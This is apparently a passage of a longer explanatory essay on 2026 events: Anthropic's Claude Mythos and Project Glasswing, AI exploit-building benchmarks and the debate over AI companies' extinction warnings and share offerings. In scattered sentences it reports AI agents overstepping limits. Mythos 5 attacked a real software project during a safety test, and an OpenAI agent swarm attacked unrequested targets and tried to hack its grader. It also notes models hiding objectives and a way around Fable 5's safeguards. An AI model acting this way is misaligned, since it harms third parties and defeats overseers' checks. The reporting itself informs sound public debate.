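However, obstacles that delay AI's benefits may not delay its harms. For example, the approval process that slows the release of a new drug would not slow the release of a new pathogen. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. But in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a safety test. The project's maintainer refused to accept the malicious code, and Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this is the kind of resilience they have in mind.

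On November 10, 2026, Lifland and colleagues predicted that AI would probably replace the best AI researchers in 2027. Kapoor and colleagues, who published their essay the same day, see a "growing chasm" between open-ended tasks and those whose results a computer can check, at which AI has improved rapidly. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. AI could still be speeding up research that people direct, as METR estimates, but Lifland and colleagues' forecast requires AI to do the open-ended part as well. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test regularly with newer models.

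## Claude Mythos: the model Anthropic held back in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic warned in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The argument over *AI 2027* had been about abilities AI might have in a year or two, but Anthropic said Mythos already had this one. The company did not plan to offer the model to the public. OpenAI had also held back GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, but Anthropic meant to sell Mythos to selected customers.

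An attacker needs to find a flaw, a mistake in the code that leaves an opening, and then build an exploit, a program that uses the opening to crash the machine or take it over. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the ability to build exploits as one of the main reasons for limiting access.

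Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, and some might release theirs carelessly. It wrote that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe", and that defenders needed a head start. It did not predict mass death or loss of human control, so this was not a catastrophic-risk warning, and its accuracy is weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

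Anthropic provided the head start through Project Glasswing, whose launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. It also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

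### What Anthropic could show in April

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method for finding security flaws. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model to find a flaw. The model first scored each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain one. Many copies then worked at once on different files, reading the code, guessing where it might fail and running the program to test the guess. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

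One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which stretches of it have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible but did not check the start. An attacker could give a start so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed, and OpenBSD would then treat one number as both below one limit and above another. This supposedly impossible result made OpenBSD write to an invalid memory address, which crashed the machine. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have picked that run in advance, and all thousand runs together cost just under $20,000.

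The evidence on exploits was more alarming. Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model, on flaws that Firefox's makers had already repaired. Opus 4.6 built a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning.

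Outsiders could check little of this at first. More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published hashes, short codes computed from its private reports. Nobody can reconstruct a report from its hash, but once the report is public, anyone can confirm it has not changed since April. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that some of their claims were hard to verify. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, searched the public catalog in April and could tie only one entry directly to Glasswing, according to a summary on daily.dev.

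A government test provided some independent evidence within weeks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. However, the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

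Anthropic's evidence was much better than OpenAI's in 2019, when OpenAI had not measured how well any misuse of GPT-2 would work. In 2026 anyone could inspect the OpenBSD fix, and a government institute had run its own tests of the model. The partners included competitors who could have contradicted Anthropic, though Google and Amazon had also invested in it. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it had not put on general sale.

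### The charge of fear marketing

The BBC set out the accusation of fear marketing in an April article that quoted the philosopher Shannon Vallor, Emily Bender and security experts. Bender had said in 2023 that warnings of extinction make a product seem more powerful. The accusation could mean that Anthropic exaggerated what Mythos could do, or that it profited from the alarm, and either could be true without the other.

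In June, Cal Newport, the computer scientist who had written about the disappointment over GPT-5, called such warnings "doom trolling". He was reacting to an Anthropic report on self-improving AI, not Mythos. In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that companies that believe their warnings must stop building AI and try to stop everyone else, while those that don't are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

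The line about less cautious carmakers mocks an argument many founders made, that stopping would only let someone worse take the lead. The argument may be self-serving, but a person can sincerely believe it. A commenter on his post raised another difficulty, that oil companies knew their product was dangerous and hid it. If announcing a danger is cynical and hiding it is worse, a company that keeps building has no honest way to speak about risk.

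Newport also writes that companies can build useful, even revolutionary, AI products without any fear of moving toward massive harm, so doom trolling is a choice. Mythos is evidence against this. Carlini and colleagues say its hacking skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, not from training it specifically to hack. Customers want those same improvements in a coding assistant, so a company that did as Newport asks and simply built a better product might end up with the same hacking ability, and would have to decide whether to mention it.

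Some reports that month said the companies were already toning down their language. The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026) said the industry was dropping its talk of doom before selling shares, and predicted that "enterprise-grade" would replace "existential". It gave no examples of a company changing its wording, and relied mainly on Newport's report that some investors had asked founders, off the record, to stop scaring customers. The investors may well have asked, but Anthropic continued its warnings. On June 2 it wrote that an attack on any of its new partners' code "could be catastrophic", and the report that provoked Newport came out the same month. Anthropic's October prospectus listed existential risks to humanity.

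Anthropic's tone changed when the US government took the danger seriously. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners only, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Three days later the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic had to shut both off for every customer to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says officials seemed worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen the method used to find only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It described Fable 5's risks as comparable to those of models already on the market.

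This does not strictly contradict the April warning, which concerned a model without such safeguards. But on June 2 Anthropic had written that it did not have safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone, and that to its knowledge no other developer did either. A week later it released Fable 5 with safeguards it described as the most effective on any model so far. By then it had been testing them for weeks, so the June 2 statement gave customers and officials a more pessimistic view than the one Anthropic acted on a week later.

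### Did Anthropic exaggerate?

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on June 11 in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which treats the two skills separately. For building exploits, it combined about 15 tests into one scale and found Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Skeptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several tests, and that GPT-5.5's launch had caused no disaster. Epoch AI replied that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos, and that others used tests too easy to distinguish the two models.

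Some of this evidence was not independent of Anthropic. Much of Mythos's lead was on a test Anthropic had built, two tests whose development it had supported, and AISI's simulated networks. AISI's simulations are the strongest evidence of these. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that Mythos had failed the second simulation in April, but that a newer version completed both. AISI had estimated in February that AI's hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos and GPT-5.5 exceeded that pace.

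The evidence that Mythos was much better at finding flaws is weaker. While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had helped it find in an earlier version. Across 21 large organizations, Epoch AI counted 262% more serious flaws in May than in a typical month of 2025. But Glasswing also paid for an enormous amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The startup AISLE said even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognizing a known flaw may be easier than finding it.

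Mythos's weakest result came from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data whose maintainers had already searched it with several AI scanners. Mythos reported five problems, of which one was a minor security flaw, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. The lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", but that its advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

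Later figures cast doubt on that judgment. In April, contractors hired by Anthropic had given 89% of 198 flaws exactly the same severity rating as the model. By September, Anthropic's public list of findings also included some ratings from the maintainers of the affected software. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic either exaggerated the severity of these flaws or relied on inflated ratings from its model. The claim of thousands of serious flaws is probably still true, because by May the model had labeled 6,202 flaws in open-source software as serious, and half of those would be about 3,100.

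### Many flaws, few repairs

By May 22 Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had repaired 75. Anthropic's May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave three reasons for the low number. Maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some repair flaws without announcing it. Others, often volunteers, had more reports than they could handle, and a few had asked Anthropic to slow down. The update also reported that outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had examined 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos rated as serious and found that 90.6% were real, which countered the suspicion that most of the findings were false.

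The first reason grew weaker over time. In September, Garrity counted 26,153 findings. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 as fixed and 2,096 as reported but not known to be fixed. Fewer than one in ten had reached a maintainer, mainly because people had to check the findings first.

The true number of repairs is probably higher. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repairs in September. Garrity took the mismatch as a sign that nobody was reviewing the ledger properly. He also found 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them. His company competes for the attention of the same security teams, but anyone can check his figures against the ledger.

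Companies repairing their own code did better. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a new Anthropic product, repaired more than 2,100 flaws using a public model, Claude Opus 4.7. This suggests that the shortage of people to check and repair code was a bigger obstacle than lack of access to Mythos.

The overall number of reported software flaws rose sharply in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries in the public catalog for the year by November 13. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. He also said that the project that maintains the core of Linux, the system that runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than a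 thousand in October (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

Little of the increase came directly from Anthropic. VulnCheck credited it with 442 of the year's entries by November 9, or about 0.5%. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck said that AI accounted for most of the increase, but that many researchers and companies were using it. Anthropic was right that AI would find huge numbers of flaws, but Mythos was one of many sources.

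### More attacks, but familiar ones

For months, attackers seemed to gain less than defenders. In July, VulnCheck found that attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws AI had discovered, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). In September, software makers were releasing patches at record rates with no comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Martin reported that experts had still not seen such a rise by November 3.

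*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published by the NCSC on November 24, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using security-testing software that lets AI agents search a network for openings, and running it on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said the agents were fast, thorough and tireless. But according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the tools gave attackers no new abilities. The agents were also easy to detect, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

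In June Anthropic had predicted that once other companies had models like Mythos, attacks could become much more frequent and take "much more unpredictable forms". Attacks did become more frequent within six months. So far, though, the NCSC has described attackers doing familiar things faster, which contradicts the prediction about unpredictable forms.

Cornelißen reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has held steady at about 1.4%. Attackers are therefore exploiting more flaws as the total grows. At 1.4%, they would have exploited about 670 of the flaws recorded in 2025 and about 1,400 of those recorded by mid-November 2026. The second figure is only a rough guide, since attackers have had less time to use the newest flaws.

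A narrower count by Google's threat researchers also rose, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, Greig (2026) reported in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Attackers were building working exploits more quickly for flaws that software makers had already announced and repaired, perhaps by having AI compare the code before and after the repair. Google did not see a flood of attacks on unknown flaws. Exploit building was the skill that had worried Anthropic most, and attackers can use it on anyone who is slow to install updates.

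Limiting access to Mythos could at best delay such attacks, since the attackers the NCSC described had other models. By December, at least one competitor had passed the level that alarmed Anthropic in April. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger defenses and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. Defenders' head start therefore lasted less than eight months. It may have prevented some attacks, though there is no way to count how many.

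### What Anthropic gained

Glasswing had a commercial side from the first day. The announcement listed prices and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services where customers could buy access. The $100 million in credits was free use of Anthropic's own product, which presumably cost the company less than that, and it introduced the model to some of the world's largest software buyers. By October, security professionals could apply for three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models.

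The May update is the best evidence that the warning about Mythos, which most people could not buy, created demand for other models. In it, Anthropic wrote that Glasswing had already spurred many other organizations to check their code with publicly available models, and then presented Claude Security, which does this for paying customers. This supports the claim that warnings raise what customers will pay, though Anthropic did not say how many of those organizations chose its models over a competitor's or what they spent.

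The warning also had costs for Anthropic, which kept its strongest model off the general market for at least two months while OpenAI sold GPT-5.5. If the April announcement made officials quicker to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it also cost the company sales of its newest products. A company interested only in revenue might have released Mythos at once and advertised its test scores. But it would then have risked blame for any attack that followed, so caution could have been more profitable as well as safer.

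## A resignation, a call to slow down and planned share offerings, September 2026

On June 1, 2026, eight weeks after announcing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic sent US regulators a confidential draft of the documents it would need to sell shares to the public. OpenAI was preparing an offering too. By September there were reports that Anthropic might be worth nearly $2 trillion when it listed, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. That same month, as both companies prepared to sell shares, people at each warned more bluntly than before that AI could kill everyone. Critics had called such warnings sales talk for years.

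### From a resignation to a prospectus

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years studying how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reported that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff did not grasp how much was at stake. Coxon said Anthropic's staff did, but raced anyway because they thought no rival would be as careful. The founders of both companies had once given the same reason for starting them.

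Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend), replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, putting the chance of that happening within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote that the more senior the employees were, the more they worried.

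On Saturday, September 12, Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him, and Altman told *Fortune* that safety standards were "not at a place" to push AI much further. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the call for a global slowdown was gaining ground by Monday. David Sacks, who had declared the doomers wrong a year earlier, told the companies to "go ahead". President Trump rejected a slowdown. On October 26 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had publicly filed its prospectus, and it sold the shares in November.

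### What Coxon gave up

Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own their shares. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left after four and so no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, relayed a report that Coxon had worked there for only about six weeks, or a few months at most, which would also have been too short for him to own the shares.

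He still held shares in OpenAI. If warnings raise the value of every AI company, his post may have helped him a little, though it also accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. On balance he seems to have lost more than he gained by speaking, which makes his resignation much better evidence of real fear than a company's announcement. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's conduct, because he told Mills he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors and was worried about pressure to cut corners later.

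Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, so they gave up less by speaking. But they were telling potential investors, weeks before the expected listing, that their employer did not know how to control what it was trying to build. Calling this advertising assumes that it appealed to investors.

Some critics accept that the warnings are sincere. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, wrote that Coxon and his colleagues meant what they said, but that this was no reason for anyone else to believe it. He argued that practically everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalists, a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. People who have read the same books and go to the same parties can sincerely share the same mistake, so Hubinger's agreement with Coxon is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be. But Karpf's "practically everyone" is too broad. Geoffrey Hinton,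 Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had long careers in mainstream computer science before they began to warn about AI.

### An essay that warns and promises

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) begins with the benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, greatly speed up economic growth and bring "a renaissance of democracy and freedom". He then writes of the dangers that "because it is such a powerful technology, these risks are serious". The shared-assumption claim is plainly true of that sentence, because Amodei infers the danger from the same power that he expects to produce the cures, much as Drexler predicted both abundance and grey goo from self-copying machines.

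Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and he fears it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

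An investor could read much of this as good news, because a company whose models speed up its own research has a valuable product. Amodei also calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, and promises that progress "will still seem fast". He writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which might reassure potential investors.

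Other passages would make poor advertising. Amodei acknowledges that similar, though less severe, incidents had happened at Anthropic, and he says every company should act as if the OpenAI incident were its own. The botnet forecast is harder to classify. He gives a date but says only that a swarm could be capable of such an attack by then, so he would not be proved wrong if no attack happened in 2027.

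Amodei committed Anthropic itself to a fairly modest step. It would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check whether the company kept its promises and could report incidents. This addresses a real weakness in Anthropic's safety reports, which run to hundreds of pages but contain only what the company chooses to disclose. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) singles out the passage where Amodei wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The slowdown itself depended on others. Companies in democracies would have to agree on limits, which is legally difficult without government help, and democratic governments would then have to try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

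A slowdown might have suited Anthropic commercially, since a company that is losing ground may well want everyone to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers its 45% revenue growth in the third quarter disappointing by its own standards and thinks it had struggled against OpenAI. But Altman supported the call too, even though OpenAI was gaining, and a slowdown would also give companies further behind a chance to catch up with Anthropic.

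Safety advocates dislike the mixture of warning and promise for their own reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei feels obliged to open with stories about AI's great potential, and that he asserts without arguing that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz thinks the promises make the danger sound more manageable, whereas the critics who call the warnings marketing think the danger makes the promises more impressive.

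### The marketing interpretation

Four writers argued that autumn that the warnings were marketing, though they did not all make the same claim. In Jacobin, Richard Seymour wrote that when insiders say their products could wipe out humanity, they mean that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. He also thought the fantasy of extinction distracted people from the damage AI was already doing. Paris Marx, writing in Zeteo, stressed publicity. Neither argument required proof that the companies planned any of this, but each needed evidence that the warnings had the effect it described.

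Serazio treats the warnings as part of a larger effort to sell a technology that many Americans dislike. He studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Some of the commercials suggest letting AI organize a book club or write a child's fan letter. They present AI as a natural part of daily life, and in his account the talk of doom makes it seem powerful. But the themes he found are reassuring, which suggests a limit to his argument. If fear sold AI to ordinary customers, companies would probably use it in their advertisements.

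Philip Ball asks why a junior researcher's post caused such alarm when Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and Eliezer Yudkowsky had said much the same for years. He thinks it may have been the last straw for people already uneasy about AI. He also blames a habit of assuming that those who make a technology know best. The day after Coxon's post, Hinton said on the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied only "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks the industry has exploited this deference so well that its leaders now believe their own myth.

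His argument is a version of the authority claim, and it doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest. He also points to a real gap in the credentials of the people giving the warnings. People who train models for a living know a great deal about how the models behave, but that doesn't make them good at predicting how the models will affect the world. Nobody has a track record of forecasting extinctions, including the people who confidently call the danger a myth.

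### Was it a corporate plot?

In October Alexander replied that all such stories, whether about hype, distraction or regulatory capture, were "clearly false". He argues first that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, citing a survey of researchers and the examples of Hinton and Bengio. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, says he isn't worried, and he runs a $3 billion AI company. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is defending his own side.

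The argument is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the fear. It is weaker evidence that the warnings don't help the companies, because a true warning can still promote a product.

Alexander also argues that company leaders were worried about AI before they had companies. This is true of Amodei, although he was milder in 2013 and 2017 than Alexander suggests. His earlier concern helps answer the charge that he made up his fears to sell shares. But people can still have commercial reasons for when and how they express a sincere belief.

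Alexander's last argument is that these plots, if real, "would be incredibly dumb". The way other people used the warnings gives this some support, because a company that frightens people in order to impress them also gives its opponents an argument for shutting it down. The title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* states the conclusion that many readers would naturally draw. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, does not believe that AI will exterminate anyone, but he thinks the idea may strengthen the movement against the companies. Current Affairs and Merchant were already hostile to the industry, so their responses do not show how customers or investors reacted.

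Other defenders of the companies' sincerity argue that a company that cared only about sales would not delay models or pay for research that slows it down. The evidence from that summer was mixed. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow down automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorized actions. But on August 28 OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model.

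#### Do warnings peak when companies raise money?

If the warnings were a way to raise money, they should be strongest when a company is raising it. Defenders say the opposite happened in 2024, when Amodei published a mostly hopeful essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", while Anthropic was looking for investors. His 2026 essays fit the critics' account better. In January he warned of "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilization-level damage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a whole day to say hello.

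| Date | Amodei's essay | Anthropic's finances |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Describes the good that AI could do | Seeking investment |
| January 2026 | Warns of civilization-level damage | Raised $30 billion the next month |
| June 2026 | Warns that politics is too slow for AI | Sent regulators a draft share filing that month |
| September 2026 | Calls for a slowdown | Weeks from its expected listing |

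Four essays cannot settle the question, and a longer list might not either. Anthropic has raised money so often that almost anything Amodei published would have come out near a funding round. Merton's method requires a comparison with a long period in which the company needed no money, and there has hardly been one. AI also became more capable between 2024 and 2026, which gave worried people more cause for concern. The attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation were obvious triggers for the September essay, and Anthropic did not choose when Coxon resigned.

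#### Why didn't Meta use the warnings?

Meta also promotes the idea that AI will be enormously powerful, yet for years LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, ridiculed warnings of extinction. Defenders argue that if fear were good marketing, every AI company would have used it. Some cite Musk's xAI as a company that did not, an odd example because Musk has been warning about AI since 2014.

Meta's silence is good evidence that companies can attract money without warning of doom, though such warnings could still help some companies. Meta earns most of its income from advertising and gave away many of its models, so warning that powerful AI was too dangerous to hand out would have undercut its own strategy. Anthropic keeps its models on its own computers and sells access to them, mostly to businesses that want to know somebody is being careful, so a reputation for worrying about safety suits it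 much better. Anthropic could therefore have had a commercial motive for its warnings, but this doesn't show that it did.

People who call the warnings marketing can have commercial motives too. After Coxon resigned, many accounts on X claimed that the warnings were a paid campaign to strengthen OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated promoted much of this. He concedes that many well-funded groups are also trying to spread the message about AI risk. A motive for making a claim does not show that the claim is false, so his findings do not refute the charge of marketing, just as Anthropic's share sale does not refute Hubinger. Seymour and Ball, in any case, were not allies of the industry.

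### The share prices of September 14

The Monday after Amodei's essay was the first chance for shareholders to react to it. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reported that morning's prices:

| Company | Change in share price |
|---|---|
| Intel, AMD and Marvell (chips) | Down 5% to 6% |
| Nvidia (chips) | Down more than 3% |
| Amazon | Down about 1.6% |
| Meta | Up about 1.4% |
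| Microsoft | Up 1.6% |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | Up almost 2% |

An index of semiconductor companies fell almost 6%. The Nasdaq, which includes many technology companies, dropped 147 points that day, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026).

Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg. Chip makers earn money when other companies build data centers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google pay for those data centers and keep building as long as AI improves quickly. If progress slowed, they could stop building and collect the income from the data centers they already had. Amazon had done something similar after the pandemic, when it opened fewer warehouses and its cash flow surged. Another analyst, Dan Ives, expected Meta and other developers to use the time to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Luria doubted there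 would be a slowdown, because no laboratory had announced that it would stop training.

Neither the gains nor the losses support the investment claim. If investors had reasoned that dangerous AI must be powerful and therefore valuable, they should have bid up shares in Nvidia, whose chips make that power possible. According to Luria, Alphabet and Microsoft rose because they might be able to spend less on AI, not because AI seemed more valuable.

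Other news may also have moved share prices that day. Oil had climbed above $108 a barrel because of fighting in the Middle East, the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds had touched 5%, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its own rate that week. Higher rates usually hurt the shares of companies whose profits lie far in the future. This news could explain some of the fall in chip shares, which tend to swing more than the market. It explains the gains at Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet less well, since bad economic news would normally pull them down too.

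Amodei had also both warned of danger and called for a slowdown, and the analysts were talking about the slowdown. Coxon's post would be a better test of the investment claim, because it warned of extinction but came from someone with no power to slow anything down.

The larger problem is that investors could not yet trade shares of Anthropic or OpenAI on a stock exchange. Alphabet and Amazon both owned part of Anthropic, but one company's share price rose and the other's fell. Such stakes are too small a part of these companies for their share prices to show much about Anthropic's value. If a hypothetical company worth $4 trillion owns $100 billion of Anthropic, and a warning makes Anthropic 10% more valuable, the company gains $10 billion, or just 0.25% of its own value. A change in the oil price could easily move its shares by more than that.

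Betting odds are a more direct measure than Nvidia's share price of what people thought Anthropic was worth. On September 6, two days before Coxon resigned, Polymarket bettors gave Anthropic about a 60% chance of being worth at least $2 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Investors had valued it at $965 billion in its last funding round. Comparing the odds hour by hour before and after Coxon's post would test whether bettors' expectations changed, though bettors may not think like the funds that buy most of the shares.

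### How Anthropic described catastrophe to investors

The State of AI pointed out in September that Anthropic had been able to discuss extinction with little consequence for five years, but that its officers and directors would now have to sign a description of the risks and file it with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The risk section was 69,800 words long. Mills compared it with other technology companies' filings, including 50,400 words from the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 from Meta.

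Anthropic's wording on extinction was much more cautious than Hubinger's. It wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders that sufficiently advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity if developed and run without appropriate safeguards. In the full sentence, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company does not give a probability or say whether it shares the concerns. According to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

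Anthropic was more direct about particular dangers. It told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a model with the wrong goals could undermine the work meant to correct it. It said models had become better at hiding their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It said its most capable models had shown abilities that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. It also warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic accident.

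An outsider with enough access could check these passages, and they are hard to explain as boasts. Customers might be impressed that a model could end civilization, but they have little reason to be pleased that its maker may be losing the ability to test it.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents AI's power to investors mainly through its benefits. In the introduction, Anthropic wrote that AI could bring cures for major diseases within reach and would transform the economy more than electricity or the internet had. The risk factors come later, starting on page 26.

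Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was playing the danger down "quite a lot" in the filing and trying to sound like a normal company. He noted that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, that its core plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had written that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic would admit the outside evaluators but would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did.

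This is a problem for critics who think Anthropic deliberately uses fear of extinction to raise its share price. If Anthropic believed that investors would pay more for a technology that might end the world, its prospectus was the obvious place to emphasize that danger, but the company wrote a vague sentence instead. However, lawyers prefer vague sentences, and investors had already heard the blunter version from Amodei and Hubinger.

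Anthropic's legal form may also have put some buyers off. As a public benefit corporation, the company has to weigh its shareholders' interests against its stated purpose of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty could lead some investors to pay less. The founders also kept 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, so buyers could not easily force the company to put profit first.

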